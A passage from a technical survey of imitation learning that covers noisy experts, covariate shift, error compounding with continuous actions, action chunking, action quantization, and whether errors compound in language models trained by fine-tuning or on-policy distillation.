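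The fifth section gave the exponential part of the resulting penalty. According to the full theorem in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a learner that corrects its loss for the known noise has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a squared distance D² from the clean expert of at most a constant times

(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−H−2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here κ is an upper bound on an action's probability under the noise, relative to its probability under the expert and the rival policy. The bound covers only actions that the expert or the rival policy might take, and κ equals 1 when all policies are deterministic. With η = 0.05 and H = 100, the exponential factor is 187, and multiplying by the first factor gives 196, so the learner needs nearly 200 times as many demonstrations as it would from a clean expert. The paper also proves that no offline method can avoid the exponential growth, even if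 the expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise exactly.

Queries help because the noise then affects only the expert's answer. The learner is driving, so a wrong answer does not send the car on a detour, and the next question is as useful as the last. For a deterministic expert, an algorithm called NAILGUN achieves an average D² of order

log|Π| / [ (1 − α(1 + ρ))² n ]

where α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is the highest probability with which the noise picks any single action. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the penalty compared with a clean expert is a factor of 1.12 at any horizon. NAILGUN does not need to know the noise distribution. It needs α(1 + ρ) to be below 1, which ensures that the expert's intended action is always more common than any particular wrong one.

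The advantage is smaller for experts who act at random. NAIL, the algorithm for such experts, keeps a weight for every candidate policy, acts according to the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of the candidates that best predicted the expert's noisy answers. If nothing limits κ, the offline guarantee and NAIL's guarantee are both multiples of √(log|Π|/n). The table gives each multiple for 5 per cent noise, leaving out universal constants and the dependence on δ.

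| Horizon | Recorded demonstrations | Queries with NAIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 105 |
| 200 | 775 | 211 |

At 100 steps, the offline guarantee is still better than NAIL's, even though the offline figure grows exponentially and NAIL's grows linearly. NAIL's guarantee may also be improvable, since it requires about H times the proven minimum number of queries.

### Noisy teachers for language models

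*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* tests these ideas on on-policy distillation, which trains a student language model on its own outputs while a teacher model scores each token. The student samples its text at random in the standard form, but always writes its most likely token in the form suggested by the theory, also called NAIL. The experiments train NAIL by ordinary gradient descent instead of weighting every candidate policy. Both forms have a forward version, where the student learns to predict tokens drawn from the teacher, and a reverse version, where the teacher scores tokens drawn from the student.

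The simpler task was to add 31 numbers and write down the remainder of each running total after division by 7. At each total, noise replaced the teacher's digit with a random one with probability 0.2, and after the first wrong total all later digits were random. Only about 0.3 per cent of recorded answers had no error. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and both versions of standard distillation learned nothing, even after a million examples. Without the noise, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

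The rule that one error makes all later answers random is deliberately harsh, and it favours NAIL. A student that samples its text makes more errors, and the teacher's help is useless after an error. Standard forward distillation stayed near chance even without teacher noise, so the set-up accounts for some of NAIL's lead. In some milder settings, a little noise helped behaviour cloning, perhaps because it showed the learner states slightly off the expert's path.

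The other task was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9.09 per cent of the problems before training. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4 made it noisy. Much of its output became gibberish, so its accuracy fell from 59.89 per cent to zero.

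With the teacher at temperature 1, all the online methods clearly beat behaviour cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40 per cent. The student was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification may explain this result. With the noisy teacher, behaviour cloning and standard distillation failed. According to the main text, only the reverse version of NAIL still worked, but in the appendix both versions ended above the student's original score. In either case, a student learned something from a teacher that could no longer solve any problem, because the teacher's probabilities for each token still carried information.

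### Correct actions in unrepresentative states

Even when every recorded action is correct, demonstrations can misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. For example, a sensor that often breaks down in hot weather records too little of the summer, and a team that cannot follow long tasks from beginning to end may record short segments. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies demonstrations of this kind.

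Algorithms that match state distributions are a poor choice here because they treat the skewed frequencies as the target. Behaviour cloning is a more natural choice, since the skew does not change the right action in each state. But a policy that cannot be right in every state will make its errors in states with little data, and the learner may spend much of its time in those states.

The method that Seo and colleagues propose, DrilDICE, prepares for the worst plausible state distribution. It looks for the policy π that minimises

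max over d of { E_d[ loss of π ] − α · D(d, data) }

where D measures how far the distribution d is from the recorded one and α sets the penalty for distance. The distribution d also has to be one that some policy could produce. The time spent in each state must equal the time that arrives there from the starting states and, through the transition rule, from other states. Without this condition, the worst case could put all its weight on a single state that the policy gets wrong. DrilDICE estimates the ratio of d to the recorded distribution and uses it to weight the examples in behaviour cloning. The reweighting method of Spencer and colleagues in the fourth section needed a simulator, whereas DrilDICE uses only the recorded transitions.

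In a four-room grid world, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9 to 40 per cent. On a scale where the expert scores 100, behaviour cloning averaged 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. The difference was larger in the worst quarter of episodes, where behaviour cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE 80.2. DemoDICE, a distribution-matching method, scored 89.7 on average and 59.6 in the worst quarter.

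DrilDICE was tested on three simulated robots, using recordings in which the proportions of different states or actions had been changed. It had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 settings. In one of them, a walking robot scored 77.6 with DrilDICE and 30.4 with behaviour cloning. In another set of tests, which instead kept steps from particular parts of each recording, DrilDICE came first in 11 of 12 settings. Every score is an average of only five runs.

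Reweighting works only on states that appear somewhere in the data. When almost all the recorded steps came from late in each run, the walking robot still scored 48.2 with DrilDICE, compared with 8.1 with behaviour cloning. A running robot scored only 5.7 with DrilDICE and 2.4 with behaviour cloning. Its data contained hardly any examples of how to start running, which reweighting could not supply.

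## Why are continuous actions harder to imitate?

In robot control, an action is usually a list of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint or a target position for the hand. A learner almost never matches these numbers exactly, so bounds that count mistakes are of little use, as the fourth section noted. The effect on performance depends on the size of each difference and how the physical system responds to it. In some systems a small deviation dies out, while in others it grows until the robot falls over.

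### Deviations that shrink and deviations that grow

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in centimetres, and suppose that the expert's steering halves this distance at every step. If a gust pushes the car 8 cm off, it is 4 cm off one step later and 2 cm off after two. A learner that steers in the same way, but always 1 cm too far to one side, follows

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 1

and its distance approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 cm, however long the drive is. If deviations instead grew by a fifth at each step, so that x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + 1, the same error would put a car that started in the centre 26 cm off after 10 steps and about 455 metres off after 50.

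Control theorists call the first kind of system stable. The definition that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie use in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* compares two runs with different starting states and different actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that always

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ Cλ^t |x_1 − x′_1| + C Σ_{k≤t} λ^(t−k) |u_k − u′_k|

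The effect of one wrong action fades by a factor of λ per step, so an error of size e at every step shifts the state by at most Ce/(1 − λ).

A system is stable in open loop if this holds when both runs follow fixed lists of actions, regardless of the state. It is stable under the expert's control if this holds when the expert reacts at every step and the u's are disturbances added to the expert's actions. A system can have one kind of stability without the other. In the system x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, deviations grow by 20% per step under fixed actions, but an expert that plays u_t = −0.7x_t halves them at each step.

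If the learner's own control is stable, small action errors cause only a small value gap. Suppose the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and action do, and let L be the most that the learner's action changes per unit of change in the state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the value gap is then at most (2 + L)C/(1 − λ) times the learner's total action error on the expert's states. With C = 1, λ = 0.5 and L = 1, the multiplier is 6 at any horizon. But a learner that does not know the transition rule cannot check whether its control is stable.

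### Two stable systems that no simple learner can handle

The main result of *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* is that the multiplier can be exponential in H even when the system is stable both in open loop and under the expert. The proof uses a pair of systems that look the same in the recordings. In both systems, the state is two numbers, p and q, and the action adds u to the next p and v to the next q. Setting the construction's free parameter to 0.4 gives the following pair.

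| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p without control | 1.4p + 0.6q | −0.9p + 0.6q |
| Next q without control | −0.6p + 0.2q | 0.2q |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both systems converge to zero without any control input. Each converges faster under its own expert, with p reaching zero after one step and q shrinking to a fifth of its previous value at every step.

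Suppose p = 0 in every recording that shows the effect of q. Both experts then play u = −0.6q and v = 0, so the learner cannot tell from the data which system it is in. A learner that copies this and reacts smoothly to p plays roughly u = ap − 0.6q for some number a. The next p is (1.4 + a)p in system 1 and (a − 0.9)p in system 2. Deviations in p shrink in system 1 only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges do not overlap. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but the magnitude of p then grows by 15 per cent a step in both systems, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

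The trouble comes from copying the expert. In system 1, q normally damps p. The expert cancels that effect and replaces it with its own damping term, −1.4p, which never appears in the recordings. A learner that took no action would be stable in both systems, but it would not match the expert on the expert's own states.

All that remains is to give p a first small push. In the full construction, half of the episodes start in another region, where the right first action is a curved function that the learner can only estimate. Let ε be the order of the error on the expert's states that a good method achieves with the available recordings. Then for some pair of system and expert, the value gap is at least a constant times

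min( 1.05^H × ε, 1/(ML²) )

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learner's average action. The factor 1.05^H is 132 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The bound covers every policy that depends only on the current state, has a smooth average action and adds the same noise in every state. It applies however the learner arrived at the policy, whether by behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without practice, or even offline methods that are given the cost. If the system may be unstable in open loop, the gap can be larger, of order 2^H × ε up to a fixed ceiling, whatever policy the learner uses, including random policies and policies with memory. An error of 0.001 then grows about a thousandfold in ten steps.

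Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on the stable construction. As training went on, the loss on held-out expert data fell while the error when the networks were run on the system rose. Purely random actions started out worse than the trained policies and ended up better than all of them, because the effects of random pushes fade over time.

The construction is artificial, but a similar effect can occur in ordinary training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that random variation between successive updates of a network hardly changed its cloning loss but caused large swings in its long-run reward. They trace this to unstable feedback between the policy and the environment. Averaging the network's weights over recent updates helped, but many standard techniques did not.

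### Why the log-loss bound still stands

The exponential lower bound is consistent with the horizon-free bound for log-loss cloning, because the latter is useful only if D², the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole drives, is small. With continuous actions, D² need not be small.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives a one-dimensional example. The expert's action is a function of a number z between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero probability of matching the exact value at a new z. With 1,000 samples, the error is around 0.001, but the mistake rate is still 100 per cent. The learner's drives then never coincide with the expert's, so D² reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds the reward range.

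Assuming a finite set Π of candidate policies hides the difficulty of imitating continuous actions. If the expert were one of a million known functions, a few recordings would usually be enough to identify it exactly. But no finite set contains every smooth function, and if Π contains only a close approximation of the expert, the dynamics can amplify the small errors that remain.

### Committing to several actions at once

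The 1.05^H bound does not rule out better performance by policies that do not react smoothly to the current state. For example, suppose the learner does not know the sign in the system x_{t+1} = ±1.5x_t + u_t. Under any fixed reaction u = ax, deviations grow by at least half at every step for one of the signs. A learner that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x removes the deviation within two steps. The deviation vanishes after the first step if the first guess is right, and otherwise triples before vanishing at the second.

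Robot engineers already use a more natural alternative, called action chunking. The policy predicts the next several actions from the current state and executes some or all of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth in an open-loop stable system.

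Suppose the true system is x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t, and the recordings all stay at x = 0. The learner gets the sign wrong and acts as if the system were x_{t+1} = −0.8x_t + u_t, so it plays u_t = 0.8x_t to try to cancel any deviation. If it acts one step at a time, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.6, and after 20 steps the deviation is about 12,000 times as large.

A learner that commits to four actions at a time plans 0.8x followed by three zeros, because its model predicts that the first action will remove the deviation. The actual deviation after each action is 1.6x, 1.28x, 1.02x and 0.82x. Each chunk therefore ends with less deviation than it began with, and after 20 steps only 37 per cent is left. The learner's model of the system is as wrong as before, but the deviation caused by each bad first action now shrinks during the three zero actions that follow.

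In general, the learner's plan must come from a policy that would stabilise some system, though not necessarily the true one. The total squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most a constant, independent of H, times the squared error on the recordings. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants and of the policy's sensitivity to the state.

Open-loop stability is a reasonable assumption for many robot arms. The policy usually commands a position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller steers the joints towards it, so small errors in the commands do not build up.

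Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on tool hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. A trained policy with full information about the state, run without randomness, supplied 50 or 100 successful demonstrations. The learners varied in how many actions they predicted at once and how many of those they executed before observing the state again. For each combination, three networks made 50 attempts each. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while predicting longer chunks without executing them in full helped much less. Very long chunks lowered the success rate again, as expected, since executing 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the arm without new observations for about 1.6 seconds.

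On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable in open loop, chunking was disastrous.

### Acting on old observations

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) disputes that chunking helps because the policy commits to a sequence of actions. It compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on what it observed k steps earlier.

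Their theory makes a weaker assumption about the system. Moving the state by d, or the action by d, moves the next state by at most d, so deviations need not fade. Policies may also change their action by up to d when the state moves by d. If the learner is d away from the expert's run and has an error of ε on the expert's states, its action can be off by d + ε, and the next deviation can be as large as

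d + (d + ε) = 2d + ε

Doubling at every step gives a gap of order 2^H × ε, and they construct a case that reaches it.

With chunks of k actions, all the actions in a chunk depend on the state at its start. Each can be off by d + ε, so the deviation at the end is at most (k + 1)d + kε. The multiplier k + 1 now applies once every k steps, and the gap is of order

(k + 1)^(H/k) × ε

The same bound holds for a delayed policy. In the worst case, deviations only grow, so an old observation is no further from the expert's run than a recent one. Over any k steps, each action is again off by at most d + ε, where d is the deviation at the start of those steps.

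For H = 100, the factor falls from about 10^30 with k = 1 to 26 billion with k = 10, 4.1 million with k = 20 and 2,601 with k = 50. It is still exponential in H for any fixed k. It becomes polynomial only if k is a fixed fraction of the task length, as with k = 50 here, but a policy that observes the state only twice per episode is hardly practical. Zhang and colleagues get a much better bound because the effects of old deviations fade in the systems they study. Lazzati and colleagues note that if each command sets the arm's next position more or less directly, the factors drop to H² for single actions and H²/k for chunks or delays.

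They tested the idea with diffusion policies, networks that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained the policies on human demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. Libero-90, for example, has 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay for each method, which somewhat inflates the rates for every method except the first.

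| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic tool hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay performs about as well as chunking or better. On tool hang, it closes only half the performance gap with chunking, but choosing the delay at random at each step closes nearly all of it.

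Lazzati and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real Franka arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 attempts per method. Acting on the latest observation did poorly. A fixed delay did better, but generally not as well as chunking, and random delays matched or beat chunking.

### Where the explanations of chunking disagree

Zhang and colleagues think chunking works because the policy stops reacting for a while, which lets a stable system recover. Lazzati and colleagues think the policy doesn't need to stop reacting, and that three other effects account for nearly all of the benefit.

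One reason action chunking helps is that it reduces the compounding of errors, as a delay also does. Another is that human demonstrators do not act on the current state alone. A person opening a drawer pauses at the handle for several steps before pulling, and a policy needs past observations to determine how long the pause has lasted. In Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did. But the tasks where this was most true were not the ones where chunking helped most, so pauses explain only part of the benefit.

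The remaining effect is called implicit ensembling. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the latest observation, from the one before it, and so on, and it uses all of these predictors when it runs. Training several separate networks and combining them strengthened the effect, raising success from 75.2 to 87.6 per cent on tool hang and from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent on transport. Averaging the predictions from different delays, the standard way to use an ensemble, also predicted the recorded actions on Robomimic better than ordinary chunking did. But it succeeded only 42.2 per cent of the time on tool hang, less often than using a single fixed delay, which fits this account badly.

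The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the example with the wrong sign, a learner with a delay of one step would always play the second action of its plan, which is zero, and deviations would shrink by a fifth at each step. Either method would therefore help in a stable system. Zhang and colleagues compared chunk lengths rather than delays, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of committing to a plan from the effect of acting on old information. The experiments show that human pauses are not essential, because the demonstrator was a network that reacted only to the current state.

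Control frequency also matters. The experiments of Lazzati and colleagues ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking unless each block of five actions was treated as one action. People probably correct their movements only a few times a second, so at high frequencies neighbouring actions are part of the same movement.

### Disturbing the expert while it demonstrates

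If the system is unstable in open loop, no change to the policy can help in the worst case, so the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread out enough to show how it reacts to deviations in every direction. Good experts rarely produce such data because they visit a narrow range of states.

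Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise to the expert's actions while recording. The robot carries out the noisy action, but they record the one the expert intended. In the noisy-expert model of the previous section, the recorded actions included the noise. The noise pushes the robot off its path, and the expert then demonstrates how to return. The blog reviewer in the fourth section suggested a similar method in 2010, with random disturbances to the starting states.

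If half the recordings are disturbed with noise of size σ, the total squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared training error. The bound requires a smooth system that is stable under the expert's control, though not necessarily in open loop. Plain random noise puts most of the data where the learner needs it, because the noise spreads the states most in the directions where the system amplifies disturbances, and the learner's own errors grow fastest in those directions.

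The undisturbed half of the recordings also matters. Suppose the expert moves to the origin in one step and stays there. If the action has many dimensions, noise of size σ almost always puts the robot about σ from the origin and almost never close to it. A learner can then fit every disturbed recording perfectly and still act wrongly at the origin, where the undisturbed expert spends its time, but a single undisturbed recording reveals this error.

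On HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART, but needed only one round of data and no runs by the learner. DART adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. Larger noise worked better, within limits, but recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones performed very badly. On a simulated humanoid, the simple noise was more reliable, partly because DAgger collects its data from early policies that perform badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot doing delicate work may not tolerate such disturbances.

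### Rounding the actions

Another approach is to make the actions discrete. Many robot models that use a language-model architecture round each action to one of a finite set, so exact matches become possible and the log-loss theory applies again. Rounding introduces an error ε_q that more data cannot remove.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* works out how this error grows when each step pays up to 1. For an expert that acts at random in an exponentially stable system, the gap is at most of order

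H√( log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + H²ε_q

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound requires that a small change in the state changes the probabilities of the rounded actions only in proportion. Rounding shifts the state by an amount of order ε_q, which gives the learner a chance of order ε_q at each step of choosing a quite different action. Over the episode that chance adds up to Hε_q, and such a choice can forfeit a reward of up to H. With H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the rounding term is 10.

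The paper gives two ways to make the growth linear in H, which would reduce that term to about 0.1. The first applies to a deterministic expert and evenly spaced bins. It assumes that a persistent action error of size e shifts the state by at most ge, and that the expert's action changes by at most L times any change in the state. If Lg is below 1 by some margin, the learner's reaction to its own rounding errors does not compound. With g = 2, for instance, the expert's action must change by less than half as much as the state does, which rules out experts that correct sharply.

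Bins matter here because they guarantee a small rounding error for every action. Some systems instead learn a set of codes that fits the expert's actions well on average, but such codes can map two nearly equal actions to very different values. The paper constructs a stable system where the average rounding error is tiny, yet the value gap is a constant fraction of H even with unlimited data.

The other route needs no condition on how the expert reacts. The learner also trains a model of the transition rule, simulates the whole episode from the first observed state, and plays the resulting actions without observing the real state again. This is in effect a single chunk as long as the episode. It works if the real system is stable in open loop and the model class contains the true rule, but learning a model that stays accurate over many steps may be hard. Simulating shorter stretches would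 ease that problem, though the paper leaves this to future work.

Linear growth in H is also the best possible in general when actions are rounded. For a deterministic expert, the paper proves a lower bound of order H(1/n + ε_q) for methods that learn the rule for each step only from data up to that step. The bound holds even with evenly spaced bins and a stable system.

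## Do errors compound in language models trained by imitation?

Like the drivers in the earlier sections, a language model acts in states that depend on its own earlier actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so each token the model writes becomes part of the next state. The horizon H is the length of the answer. The transition rule is known exactly because it only appends the new token to the state. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers is behaviour cloning with log loss.

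Unlike a driver, who can steer back into the lane, a language model cannot delete a wrong line it has written. It can only write that the line was wrong and continue. Whether errors compound in text depends largely on how often models correct themselves this way.

### The argument that long answers must fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token after another. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that each token has a probability ε of making the answer wrong beyond repair, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

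(1 − ε)^n

This probability halves about every 70 tokens if ε is 1 per cent, and about every 700 if ε is 0.1 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be correct.

The formula describes the fourth section's example, where one mistake forfeits the remaining reward, in the case where only the outcome is rewarded. Compared with a perfect expert, the value gap is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is at most εn. The gap grows linearly with n at first, not quadratically. Covariate shift doesn't contribute to it, because until the first mistake the model is in states that the expert could have reached. The same formula would apply to a human author who made one uncorrectable mistake in every thousand words.

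The algebra is right, but the assumptions are disputed. Miranda lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The third assumption matters most. Suppose instead that after going wrong, a model gets back on track with probability 0.01 at each token. The table compares the chance that it is on track at the end of the answer under the two assumptions, with ε = 0.001 in both columns.

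| Tokens | No recovery | Recovery with probability 0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.91 |

With recovery, the chance levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.91, however much the length grows. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to systems in which a program such as the proof checker Lean rejects wrong steps so the model can retry them.

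The error rate ε depends on the training data, but the argument also treats it as a fixed property of the model. For a deterministic expert inside the policy class, Foster and colleagues' theorem gives a bound, independent of answer length, on the probability that the model disagrees with the expert anywhere in an answer. If that probability is 0.1 after training, the error per token is about 0.001 for answers of 100 tokens and about 0.00001 for answers of 10,000.

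### What models do after their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so only the execution could go wrong.

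All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn, far above the first-turn rate, to produce that result. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

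They then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn after a clean history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. This is covariate shift in the sense of the earlier sections, because the error rate is higher on the learner's own states than on clean ones. A good predictor of text should also behave this way, since a page with many mistakes usually continues with more.

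The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible cause is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason at length.

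Sinha and colleagues point out that, under the formula, reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent increases the length at which half the attempts succeed tenfold, so progress that looks small on short tests can be large on long tasks. When they asked for the whole sum in one turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Under the formula, that requires no more than about one fatal error in 10,000 steps.

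Results on longer tasks are similar. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. If failures came at a constant rate during a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 97 per cent of one-hour tasks, compared with half for the March 2025 model.

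ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but barely affected the doubling time. A downward correction of that size would still leave a horizon of about 12 hours.

Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate for such agents in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, which makes the time horizon a half-life, as in radioactive decay. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task. If so, agents do better than a constant rate would predict on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The rate could fall even if agents don't repair their mistakes. If some tasks are easier than others, the hard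 ones produce most of the early failures, so the failure rate among the remaining runs falls.

METR's results show that long tasks need not stay out of reach in practice. However, the results don't test imitation alone, because the agents also learned by reinforcement learning and can run their code and read the error messages.

### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to text, with the teacher scoring each token that the student writes. The usual objective is to minimise

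E_π [ Σ_h KL( π(· | s_h) ‖ π_E(· | s_h) ) ], where KL(π ‖ π_E) = Σ_a π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / π_E(a | s) ]

The average is over texts that the student generates. This direction of the divergence, with the student's distribution first, is called reverse KL. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher.

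A version that takes less computation grades only the token the student generated, using log π_E(a | s) − log π(a | s). If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the grade is +0.6. The teacher doesn't need to generate any text, since a single pass over the finished text yields all the grades.

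*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces on-policy distillation to DAgger and to earlier distillation on teacher-written text. Two papers from 2024 combined these approaches. GKD (Agarwal et al.) lets the designer choose both the share of student-written text and the divergence. MiniLLM (Gu et al.) applies reverse KL to whole answers, so it also accounts for how a token changes the states that follow. Many later methods ignore that effect by treating the student's texts as fixed when computing each update.

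Developers have since used on-policy distillation to train production models, including Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash. The usual justification for this method is that fine-tuning on recorded answers lets errors compound.

### When the student can copy the teacher

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested that justification in a realizable setting, where the student can represent the expert. They made the expert by improving a base model on a task with reinforcement learning. They then trained the original base model, which had the same architecture, to imitate the expert, either by fine-tuning on the expert's answers or by on-policy distillation. For comparison, they also fine-tuned students on answers from a source outside the student's model class.

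| Task | Base model | Source outside the class | Longest answer in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ground-truth solutions | 1,024 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.2-3B, after training on worked reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, over 95% accurate | 4,096 |
| DeepScaleR (competition maths) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Not tested | 8,192 |

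Fine-tuning on the representable expert's answers matched the expert on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than this. On Countdown and GSM8K, fine-tuning on answers from outside the learner's class fell well short of the expert.

Side effects followed the same pattern. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training, both methods came close to the representable expert, while the student trained on outside answers did much worse. During GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most half a point with the representable expert and by more than two points with the outside one. These results point to the answers the student copied as the cause of such forgetting, which other researchers had attributed to fine-tuning itself.

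The results agree with Foster and colleagues' theorem and are hard to reconcile with the view that long answers alone make fine-tuning fail. But the experts were also unusually easy to copy. Each was a retrained version of the model the student started from, so it probably wrote similarly. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the expert being in the student's class from the effect of the expert being close to the student's starting point.

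The comparison with outside experts also doesn't include on-policy distillation, so it shows that fine-tuning fails there, but not that on-policy distillation would have done better with the same expert. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies with large teachers and small students for that claim. The GSM8K experiment in the seventh section, with a student much smaller than its teacher, also suggests it.

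### An advantage with only one step

To separate misspecification from compounding errors, Zhang and colleagues treat a complete answer as a single action. The horizon is then 1, so no error can lead to a later one.

Suppose a maths problem has a short solution that only a large model can carry out, and a longer method with two versions, one of which is right. The teacher writes the short solution 99.9 per cent of the time and the correct long one 0.1 per cent. The student can write only the long versions. Among 1,000 recorded solutions, on average only one is long enough for the student to use. With probability 0.37 there is none, and the student has to guess between the two long versions even though the teacher is always right.

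With on-policy distillation, the student generates both long versions. The teacher assigns probability 0.001 to one and 0 to the other, so a single comparison is enough to tell them apart.

In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student policy gives to an answer and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the example, C is 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any offline method there are problems where the average gap after n recordings is at least of order

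min( 1, C log|Π| / n )

even though both the expert and the best student policy are perfect. If the student's class contains the expert, the two policies can be the same, so C = 1 and the extra cost vanishes.

The online guarantee replaces C with a measure of how well the student's starting model covers the good answers. If the starting model writes each long version half the time, this measure is only 2. The guarantee also requires the teacher's scores to rank the student's possible answers roughly by reward, or to differ from the reward only in ways that the student cannot express.

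A geometric example shows why this condition is needed. An answer is a point (x, y) in the plane, and it earns a reward of 1 if y is not negative. The expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so 97.7 per cent of them earn the reward. One student's answers must be centred on the line x = 0. Minimising reverse KL moves their centre to (0, 2), where the student's reward equals the expert's. Another student's answers must be centred on the line y = x. The closest their centre can get to the expert's is (0, 0), where they earn the reward only half the time. They would earn it much more often at (2, 2), although that point is further from the expert's centre.

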